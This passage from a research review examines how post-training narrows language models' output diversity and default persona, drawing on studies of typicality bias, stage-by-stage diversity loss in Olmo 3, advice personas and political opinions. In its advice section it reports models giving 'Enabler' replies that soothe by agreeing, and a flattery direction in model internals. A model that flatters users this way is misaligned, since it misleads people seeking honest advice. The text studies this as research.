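Any positive α raises the reference distribution to a power above 1. If α equals β, the power is 2. For three equally good answers with shares of 60, 30 and 10%, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives new shares of about 78, 20 and 2%. The effective number of answers falls from 2.5 to 1.8. At the same power, a 9 to 1 preference between two equally good answers becomes 81 to 1, while an unbiased reward would not change this ratio.

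One test for the bias used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation above average in relative familiarity was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be preferred than an answer one standard deviation below. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

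The HelpSteer result is the stronger evidence, because the wider test doesn't hold correctness fixed and one of its datasets uses ratings from GPT-4 rather than people. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign clear writing a higher probability, so some of the measured α could reflect a preference for better answers.

The size of the effect in training is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using their α of 0.57 in the formula without converting it gives a power of about 30 when β = 0.02. If every answer is 200 tokens long, α has to be divided by 200, and the power is only 1.14 with β = 0.02 and 3.9 with β = 0.001. The data support a positive α much better than they support any particular amount of narrowing.

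Better reward models would not remove the bias, since a perfect model of biased preferences is also biased (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). The same paper reports that some models are more varied than the data they are meant to match, so collapse is not guaranteed.

### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling, the remedy in Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, for example, the user asks for five with a probability for each. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any request, and the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list.

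In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level from direct prompting. On poems, the preference-trained Tülu 3 70B kept 24% of its base model's diversity with direct prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling. People rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 with direct prompting and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). But asking for five jokes without probabilities already scored 2.93. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities added about 0.3 points over asking for a list alone.

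An independent test found no advantage for verbalized sampling over asking for a plain list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gave models simple questions with many valid answers and measured how many of those answers they covered. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when told to list them all and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the method's benefit probably comes from having the model write several answers in one reply, where it can avoid repeating earlier ones.

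The remedy's success is good evidence that trained models can still produce varied answers, but weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for a list would reduce repetition whatever the cause. The method also uses more computation than asking for a single answer, and smaller models sometimes write worse under the longer instructions.

### From answers to personas

All of these results concern probabilities of answers. To get from answers to personas, add up the optimum over everything a given speaker z might write:

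new share of z ∝ old share of z × average of exp(r/β) over z's answers.

If that average is the same for every persona, their shares don't change. For example, a reward for brevity could reduce a commuter, a shopkeeper and a resident to a single short reply each while leaving their shares the same. If raters prefer one persona's manner, its share can grow sharply. An impartial speaker who starts with a 1% share, and whose answers all earn 0.1 more than any other persona's, rises to 60% at β = 0.02 and to 99.6% at β = 0.01. In RLVR with a weak penalty, a persona's multiplier is roughly proportional to how often its answers are correct.

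Typicality bias can change which persona is most common, because it acts on individual wordings. For example, suppose a reference model expresses one persona 60% of the time, spread evenly over 100 different replies, and another 40% of the time, always with the same reply. Squaring the probability of each reply and rescaling them to sum to one raises the second persona's share to 98%.

The difference in reward between personas has to be measured, and it will vary with the raters and the tasks. The formula also applies to each prompt separately, so its solution for an ordinary question about a bypass implies nothing about the answer when a user asks for a pirate's opinion of the bypass. If the model stored its behaviour for each prompt independently, training on ordinary questions would not change how it answers as a pirate. In a real network all prompts share the same parameters, so the change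 may spread to other prompts, and the theory does not predict how far.

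## At which training stage variety is lost

Any stage of post-training could narrow a model's output, so finding the stage responsible requires measuring the output before and after each one. It is easy to blame the wrong stage, as people did in the first widely discussed case of narrowing.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In 2022 researchers compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci, and found the newer model more predictable. Asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no one answer, in nearly the same words each time. When the researchers rewrote the middle of a reply, the model usually still reached the same ending. Asked for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the replies turned into nonsense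 before they became varied.

The researchers attributed this to RLHF, and for months nobody corrected them. OpenAI's documentation then showed that text-davinci-002 had received only supervised fine-tuning, on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. OpenAI had used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003.

In early 2023 other researchers repeated the random-number test with the successor, which did not favour 97. Across four prompts, the base model was not consistently more varied than the two trained models. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, and pointed out that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, whereas ordinary SFT has no such penalty. How close the penalty keeps the model depends on β, as the arithmetic of the KL optimum shows.

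The random-number test measures the spread of a single number, so it covers very little of what people meant by collapse. One experienced user reported that text-davinci-003 wrote Japanese waka verse with only greeting-card sentiment, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its subjects and even its verse form. In an anecdote from OpenAI, a model trained too hard to produce positive text ended every story at a wedding party. Next-token entropy can miss this kind of sameness, because such a model may still have many possible next words at each step.

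The episode also did not cleanly separate SFT from preference training. Imitating only top-rated samples is a supervised method, but the raters select the data, much as a reward would. OpenAI also drew those samples from all its models, possibly including some trained with RLHF. The collapse depended on context too. When the prompt imitated a Python session that printed a random integer, text-davinci-002 spread its choices more evenly than davinci did.

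### Early controlled comparisons

To compare training stages, researchers needed models whose training they knew. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on tasks including summarisation. According to Karouzos and colleagues, RLHF reduced both per-input variety, which is the variety among many answers to one request, and across-input variety, which is the variety among answers to different requests. A fall in across-input variety means that replies to unrelated questions have begun to resemble each other. This is closer to what people mean by a single voice, though repeated formatting could also produce it.

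O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, tested a series of models after each step of a controlled fine-tuning pipeline. They measured variety in next-token predictions separately from variety in finished outputs, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently. This helps to explain the earlier dispute, in which one side measured probabilities for a single number and the other read whole poems. Karouzos and colleagues cite the study as tracing collapse in creative tasks to the reward step.

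### Four measures of variety

The most detailed stage-by-stage evidence comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters: the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics and other reasoning, instructions, stories and contested questions. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the researchers assessed only the final answer.

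The main measure is semantic distance. A separate network converts each answer into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the average distance over all 120 pairs of the 16 answers. Identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number. It is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the 16-by-16 cosine matrix divided by 16, and sum to 1. This is the formula for the effective number of personas, with eigenvalues in place of shares. The score runs from 1 for identical answers to 16 for unrelated ones. It isn't a count of the kinds of answer, since 16 different answers that form no groups score 1.9 if every pair has a cosine of 0.88. Because both measures use the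 same cosines, their agreement isn't independent confirmation, as the paper acknowledges.

The lexical measure counts distinct runs of one to five tokens and corrects for length by dividing by the number expected if tokens were drawn at random from the vocabulary. This is the index of distinct word sequences that rose sharply on the story task.

The contradiction measure uses a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each pair of answers, the measure subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication, and the score is 1 minus the average of these differences. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything higher means contradictions outweigh implications. The classifier compares sentences by position, first with first and second with second, so two answers that make the same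 points in a different order may be scored as less alike than they are.

### Losses at each stage

Averaged over all tasks, semantic distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic distance. Its open-ended rows average the published results for four tasks: general instructions, story prompts, contested questions and requests from real users.

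| Models and tasks | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Think, open-ended | −60 | −5 | +3 | 39 |
| Instruct, open-ended | −56 | −10 | −2 | 33 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think appears to lose nearly all its variety at SFT, which leaves little to lose at DPO, whereas Instruct loses a good deal at DPO as well. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. Think's SFT examples came from just two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources, and a model that imitates two similar teachers will produce a narrow range of text.

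Instruct's SFT stage increased variety. It started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's variety, and further SFT on broader data raised this to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety in one case and partly restored it in the other, which is good evidence that the algorithm itself isn't to blame. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two runs started from different checkpoints and nobody trained the base model on each dataset separately.

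On open-ended requests, which matter most for personas, the contrast between the two lines largely disappears, and SFT accounts for most of the loss of variety in both. Instruct's large DPO losses came mainly from summaries, mathematics, predicting the output of code and a test of common misconceptions. At DPO, it lost 63% of the base model's variety on questions about code but only 2% on real users' requests.

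The contested questions come from PRISM, a dataset built to capture people's disagreements about how models should answer. Both lines kept only 22% of the base model's semantic distance on these questions, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The paper's claim that value-laden prompts show the steepest collapse doesn't hold for the whole category. Think kept 52% on the user requests, which the paper also classes as a test of value pluralism, and only 20% on one set of news summaries, where a single perspective is rarely a concern.

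On the contested questions, wording became more varied as meanings converged. The lexical score rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in Think. Part of that rise probably comes from the base model repeating itself at a low temperature, since it scored 0.38 at the recommended setting. On grade-school mathematics, however, the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The final RL stage changed little on average. Think regained some variety, mainly in summaries, code and instructions. Instruct lost 5% on average, or about 2% excluding the grade-school mathematics problems, where RL removed 37% of the base model's variety. Olmo's RL stage omits the KL penalty, and these results fit the theory that the outcome of such training depends on where the model starts and which answers earn the reward.

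The RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the variety on average. This is only weak evidence that RLVR preserves variety, because most of these models had also changed little in other ways. They solved 50 to 61% of the grade-school problems at the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a judge rated their stories about equal to the base model's. Their variety may have changed little because the training had little effect on their behaviour overall.

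The exception is a coding model that was trained with RL for longer. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, its first-attempt success rose from 2% to 67%, and the semantic distance between all its answers did not fall. But when measured with an encoder designed for code, the distance between its correct programs was 0.124, compared with 0.168 for the base model's and 0.126 for Think's. The base model solved so few problems that its figure is unreliable, and a comparison of program structure showed almost no change. Still, RL alone may have narrowed the correct answers about as much as the whole Think recipe did.

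The 93% average also hides a split on general instructions. Three of the six RL-Zero models kept 97 to 100% of the base model's semantic distance, while the three trained on coding, on following checkable instructions and on a general mixture kept only 49 to 56%. General instructions resemble ordinary requests to an assistant, so RL without any SFT can narrow the kind of answer in which a default persona would appear.

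None of these models went through RLHF, which most people blame for the assistant's uniform manner. DPO is the nearest equivalent in the Olmo pipeline.

### Wrong answers and written reasoning

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct answers alone for six tasks with checkable answers. On mathematics, 57 to 64% of the loss of variety remained. Most of the loss remained on the instruction-following test and less than 10% on HumanEval, with the other tasks between these two. For the grade-school problems, the Vendi score among correct answers fell from 1.7 in the base model to 1.3 in Think.

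Majority voting, which takes the most common of a model's repeated answers, is a way to check measured variety without relying on embeddings alone. Voting helps most when attempts fail in different ways. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a version of Think prevented from reasoning both answered about 49% correctly at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the other model. Since the two models began with about the same accuracy, the measured variety seems to track something that matters in practice.

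Karouzos and colleagues created the restricted version of Think to test whether written reasoning causes the sameness. They made the Think models answer directly by supplying an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply. Semantic distance on contested questions rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41 in the base model, and variety did not recover in mathematics either. The researchers conclude that training had built the narrowing into the model's weights.

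Their claim that no task recovered is too strong. On the three summarisation tasks, distance roughly doubled without reasoning, and for summaries of Reddit posts it reached 0.32, compared with 0.35 for the base model. Quality also fell. On one set of news stories, the share of summaries preferred to a human reference dropped from 98% to 50%, so much of the regained variety may consist of worse summaries. The conclusion is well supported for contested questions, but the study did not measure variety in the reasoning itself.

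### Whether supervised fine-tuning creates the sameness

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) also found that most convergence was present after SFT (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*). They drew 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models of two sizes each. After SFT, the average similarity between answers to the same request was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, so the low setting used in the larger study doesn't explain the pattern. This comparison has no base model, so it cannot show how much SFT itself contributed.

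Their explanation is that SFT reveals preferences acquired in pretraining. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors about other subjects, then asked for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For four of the five, the model clearly favoured one image, such as a river for time, though none of the training examples contained that image.

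They then added one new metaphor for each subject. When the metaphor used the image the model already preferred, that image rose to between 48 and 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1 to 12% of answers. The model did not adopt deliberately odd food images at all. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers.

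Fortier and colleagues conclude from this that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up weakens that claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough to teach it. An assistant's way of greeting, hedging and setting out advice can appear in thousands of SFT examples. The original experiment shows that a single example has little effect on an established preference, but it doesn't show that a large, uniform dataset cannot create a new one.

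They also report that suitable prompts make base models converge much as trained models do. If so, part of the variety lost at SFT is lost because the prompt now implies something different. In terms of the mixture equation, SFT fixes the speaker and the kind of document, which reveals how similar that speaker's outputs already were.

### Average style and variety of style

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, appears to contradict all of this by finding no significant difference between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The study counted 24 features, such as semicolons, headers and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs per model. It divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of training text, or of similar text where the training data was unavailable. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as that text does. Mahapatra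 compared the average ratios for four pairs of models:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-values are weak evidence for Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training has no effect. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and the test had so little power that even a thirteenfold rise was not statistically significant. Its power was low because the ratios vary so widely. OLMo's tuned model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the reference text, where they hardly occur, and that one feature supplies roughly 87 of the 104.6 points in its average. The Mistral models also aren't a true pair, since the base model is version 0.3 and the tuned one is version 0.2.

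Even if they were precise, these ratios would describe a model's average style, not how much its outputs differ from each other. A model that puts two semicolons in every essay has the same average as one that puts twenty in every tenth essay and none in the rest, but only the second model's use of semicolons varies between essays. The prompts also all asked for expository essays, while the reference text covered every kind of writing. As Mahapatra argues, that mismatch alone would raise the rate of headers and lists, even if post-training changed nothing.

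Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured variety of style and found a large loss. They cut off human stories partway through and had the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue each one five times at each of four training stages. They then embedded each continuation using a network trained to represent style rather than content. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the variance in style across stories was 6.0 times the human level in the base model, 0.84 times after SFT, 0.49 after DPO and 0.52 after RLVR.

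The base model was far more varied than the human writers, and SFT brought the variance close to theirs. However, the style of the typical continuation moved further from the human stories at SFT and again at DPO. The prompt format also changed at SFT. The base model was given only the story, while the later models were given an instruction to continue it, in a chat template.

Within a single story, the timing was different. Variance among the five continuations was still 83% of the base level after SFT, then fell to between 37 and 43% after DPO and RLVR. Most of the narrowing on this measure therefore came during preference training, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that most of the semantic loss on story prompts came during SFT. Both results can be true, since the models, prompts and measures all differ. SFT may largely fix what a model writes about but leave its style varied until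 DPO. The timing in Olmo may not be general, because Li and colleagues found that style narrowed less uniformly between the base and final models of three other families.

Their most relevant result for personas compares style across sources. Human-written stories from *The New Yorker* differed sharply in style from those in two collections of non-professional fiction. After RLVR, the model's continuations of all three were almost indistinguishable in style, with the largest gap between sources falling from 0.61 to 0.01. Each opening provides hundreds of words of evidence about its author, but the final model's style depended little on that evidence. Asking a model to continue a story isn't quite asking it to imitate the author, but a text predictor would have imitated the author without being asked.

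### From varied answers to varied personas

Low variety limits how many different personas can be producing a model's answers, provided that they would say different things. Suppose two personas would give answers at a semantic distance of 0.4 from each other, and each always repeats itself exactly. If the rarer one supplies a share p of the answers, the average distance between two random answers is 2p(1 − p) × 0.4. For this to equal the 0.09 measured on contested questions, p must be about 13%. Any variation within each persona would account for some of the 0.09 and lower the limit. So if the base model's spread on those questions came from personas with clearly different views, post-training has made most of them rare in the model's default answers.

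An encoder that mainly captures meaning would produce similar vectors for a cheerful nurse and a weary sergeant who both recommend rest and fluids. A model could therefore keep both voices and still score close to zero for variety. Style vectors would probably separate the two, but a switch from paragraphs to bullet points could also look like a change of speaker.

High variety is also hard to interpret. One storyteller can invent 16 plots, and a base model can drift into 16 irrelevant subjects without sounding like a recognisable speaker in any of them. On the contested questions, Think had a contradiction score of 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, so Think's answers still conflicted slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected several points of view or a single incoherent one. They distinguish the statistical spread of outputs from the presence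 of different perspectives, and they measured only the spread.

All of these comparisons also cover only the default spread and don't test the reachable range. Even for the default spread, someone has to identify the speakers by classifying the answers according to who seems to be talking, as Kumar and colleagues classified advice by its stance.

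## The character a model shows when none is requested

When people ask strangers for advice, some strangers comfort them, some challenge them, and some list practical steps. Kumar and colleagues used this variety to study the default persona of language models. They collected 1,281 posts from 13 Reddit communities, on subjects from debt to domestic violence, and paired each with its top-rated comment. Then they asked three frontier models to answer the same posts, without naming the community or requesting a persona.

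### Five ways of giving advice

A judge model scores each reply on two scales. The first rates how the reply is likely to feel to the reader, from −1 for confrontational to 1 for soothing. The second, from −2 to 2, combines respect for the reader's freedom to choose with respect for the facts. A reply that distorts reality or treats the reader as powerless scores −2. Plain instructions, such as how to file a legal form, score 0. A reply that engages with the reader's values and responsibilities in a way the reader can act on scores 2.

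Together, the two scores assign each reply one of five personas. If the second score is positive, a confrontational reply is a "Stoic" and any other reply is a "Healer". If it is negative, a confrontational reply is a "Doomer" and any other reply is an "Enabler", which soothes by agreeing. A neutral, practical reply is a "Technician". The rule classifies some borderline replies oddly. For example, practical instructions in a warm tone count as enabling even if they are accurate.

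One model did not reply to one post, which left 1,280 situations. The table gives each of the three judges' figures for the share of Healer replies, followed by the effective number of personas.

| Replies | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments | 46.2%; 3.87 | 13.8%; 4.65 | 14.5%; 4.37 |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8%; 1.01 | 78.8%; 2.10 | 92.0%; 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5%; 1.24 | 63.4%; 2.82 | 75.3%; 2.34 |
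| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3%; 1.45 | 55.4%; 3.10 | 65.4%; 2.78 |

All three judges' labels showed the models to be more reassuring and less varied than people, but only GPT-5.4-nano's showed a nearly total collapse. By its labels, the share of human comments outside the Healer class ranged from 26% for domestic violence to 93% for posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong. GPT-5.1's share never exceeded 1.1%.

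Much of the variety in the human comments comes from bad advice, though. GPT-5.4-nano labelled 41% of them as Enabler or Doomer. If we count Enablers as Healers and Doomers as Stoics, as Kumar and colleagues do when setting training targets, the human effective number falls from 3.87 to about 2.2. The models' numbers fall to between 1.0 and 1.2, so they still have only about half the human variety.

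### Reassurance at each training stage

These frontier models have no public base versions, so Kumar and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to see when the reassuring default appears during training. This table shows the percentage of replies to 1,652 situations that were Healer replies.

| Checkpoint | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.9 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
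| After SFT | 70.2 | 27.0 | 24.8 |
| After DPO | 78.2 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| After RLVR | 74.0 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Human comments | 42.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 |

All three judges' labels show a rise in reassurance, but only GPT-5.4-nano's show the fall in variety described earlier. In the other two judges' labels, Healers replaced many of the Enablers, so a study of the range of personas a model shows by default should report which personas became more or less common, as well as how many there were.

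The estimated contribution of each stage also depends on the judge. With GPT-5.4-nano, most of the rise comes from SFT, while with Qwen3.5-27B it is split about equally between SFT and DPO. But with all three judges, RLVR, the only reinforcement learning in this pipeline, reduced the Healer share by 4 to 6 points.

The base model hardly offered any constructive challenge, so post-training did not remove it from the default. Stoic replies made up 0.7 to 2.7% of the base model's output, depending on the judge, compared with 0.9 to 2.8% of the final model's and 12 to 33% of the human comments. The variety in the base model's personas also had little to do with the situation. Its agreement with the human choice of persona was 0.04 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the final model. The base model might have been blunter if its prompt had looked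 like a Reddit thread.

### Restoring the missing approaches

Training a model on human replies can widen its range of personas but make its replies worse. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the final Olmo model on 6,610 human replies, and the effective number of personas, based on GPT-5.4-nano's labels, rose from 2.33 to 4.22, slightly above the human 4.08. But in 127 of the 199 situations where the human had offered a constructive challenge, the fine-tuned model produced a Doomer reply instead.

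In a blind study, 178 people with experience giving advice compared six replies to each of four situations. On seven-point scales, they rated the imitating model 1.9 points lower than the original for tone, 1.5 points lower for truth and accountability, and 1.2 points higher for potential harm. The researchers had predicted the opposite when they registered the study. Two variants that wrote out a plan or rationale before imitating the human reply did about as badly. Raters placed each of the three above the original model only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person would want now and for what would help in the longer term. The raters did not see the human comments, so they may have disliked the manner the models copied, or only the poor quality of the imitation.

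A better recipe teaches the approach first and the quality second. The model wrote candidate replies with guidance from the human examples, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those whose approach matched the human one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the quality of the advice, using a judge that never saw the human reply. The final model pushed back in about half of the situations that warranted it, compared with roughly 16% for the original. It also pushed back in 6.4% of situations that did not warrant it, about half the imitating model's rate. The reinforcement learning step increased the match with the human approach to 40.7%. Reward training can therefore make a model's default character more responsive to the situation if the starting model already varies and the reward favours good advice of every kind.

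In a second study, 159 raters ranked this model above the original 56.3% of the time on how likely it was to help in the longer term, but 49.5% of the time on what the person would want now. If the comparisons used in RLHF mostly capture immediate appeal, they would do little to steer training towards the more varied model. The raters also scored its potential harm 0.21 points higher than the original's, though the model judges had predicted less harm. This is a modest success, and neither study followed anyone who acted on the advice.

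### A signal the replies do not follow

The original model's default is narrow even though its internal state contains information about which approach suits the situation. Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal state, to predict which of three constructive approaches fitted each post. Just before the model began its reply, the probe was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three approaches. The replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. Of the situations that called for a challenge, the probe identified 75%, while the replies challenged constructively in 5%.

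Much of that information is in the wording of the post, since a probe given only the network's initial representation of the words scored 59.9%. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so a more direct test is to change the internal state and see whether the replies change. Adding a direction derived from examples of constructive pushback raised warranted pushback from 16% to 39%, and unwarranted pushback from 1% to 5%. Subtracting a direction associated with flattery raised warranted pushback only to 20%, so making a model less flattering does not necessarily make it more challenging. Steering changed the mix of personas but did not reliably improve the advice.

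### Opinions and values

Opinion surveys provide a clearer human benchmark than advice, because pollsters know what share of people give each answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center and recorded the probability of each option. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched a group of people's answers. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls less when probability shifts to a neighbouring option than to a distant one.

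OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for how closely its answers matched those of very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 matched both groups less closely, scoring 0.661 and 0.721, and was closer to liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and on contentious topics its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates without reflecting the disagreement within those groups. The two models differ in more than RLHF, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

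In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They interviewed the models on 59 economic questions, had a judge sort the free-text answers into the survey's options, and measured what share of the answers would have to change to match the human distribution. The average was 25 to 27% for the base models and 37 to 46% for the post-trained ones, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Most of the prompts named a demographic group, but the base models also did better with the prompt that named none. Their advantage comes partly from spreading answers widely, since choosing every option equally often would have scored 27%. On a second measure, which gives credit for near misses, the base models clearly beat this equal split.

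The researchers also asked the models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option. Two of the three post-trained models did this more accurately than their base versions, even though post-training had made their own answers less like the public's.

A model can match a survey more closely without giving more varied responses, because it can concentrate on a popular answer. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Post-training improved the model's match with the World Values Survey but worsened it with two other surveys.

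Besides concentrating probability on a model's most likely answer, training can change which answer that is. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predicted the choices of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every pair, the base model predicted these choices better than its post-trained version. The models' most likely answers also matched people's choices less often after post-training, which would not have happened if training had only made the models more certain of the same answers. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models, but it grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

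### Where a model's stance comes from

The default voice is easier to recognise in open-ended text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the base and post-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The base model wrote as whichever speaker the opening made likely. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The post-trained model answered both in the same neutral, explanatory voice.

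Tam also measured the models' internal states along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The standard deviation of the scores across the 84 prompts fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the post-trained one. Because she derived the direction from the post-trained model, the base model's scores are more reliable as a measure of spread than of partisanship. A single balanced voice can emerge without reinforcement learning, since Llama 3.1's post-training used SFT, selection of the best sampled answers, and DPO instead.

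In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found evidence that SFT is the main source of default stances. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics throughout training, and a judge classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. One SFT dataset, WildChat, consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Training a small Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. The synthetic Alpaca dataset leans towards support, and training on it raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

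Bhatia and colleagues then applied DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard RLHF algorithm) with ordinary preference data. They report minimal further change. This slightly understates the effect, since PPO moved answers on climate change 20 points towards support, but most shifts were smaller than those from SFT. The better and worse answers in such data usually differ in style and seldom in stance.

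The researchers created pairs of answers that took opposite sides to test the algorithms with a stronger signal. DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. PPO moved it by no more than 2 points in either direction, probably because its KL penalty kept the model near its SFT starting point. A weaker penalty allowed more movement. In this setup, reinforcement learning mostly preserved the stance that the model had learned from SFT.

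### Convergence between companies

If different companies' models share a default, users cannot restore variety by switching between them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

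The similarity between random answers to different requests, 0.1 to 0.2, is too low a baseline for these figures, because answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. By this standard, the least similar pairs of models in the original study gave answers about as different as two answers expressing separate ideas. Some of the effect remains, because the original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

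The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of answers, rivers and weavers, but Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 90.2% of a set of the original answers and weavers in only 3.3%. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

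The agreement on rivers is real, but neither study measured how often people would choose the same image. Post-training may not be the cause of the agreement, because in the metaphor experiment by Fortier and colleagues, a Llama base model favoured rivers after light fine-tuning on examples that contained none.

Political opinions are more direct evidence of a shared persona than a shared metaphor, which is weak evidence. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal), and seven of them fell between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

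*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models, when responding to moral dilemmas, gave more weight to values associated with liberals than the average American does. Models from different companies also differed systematically. However, the study used few questions and responses.

### When a narrow default is a fault

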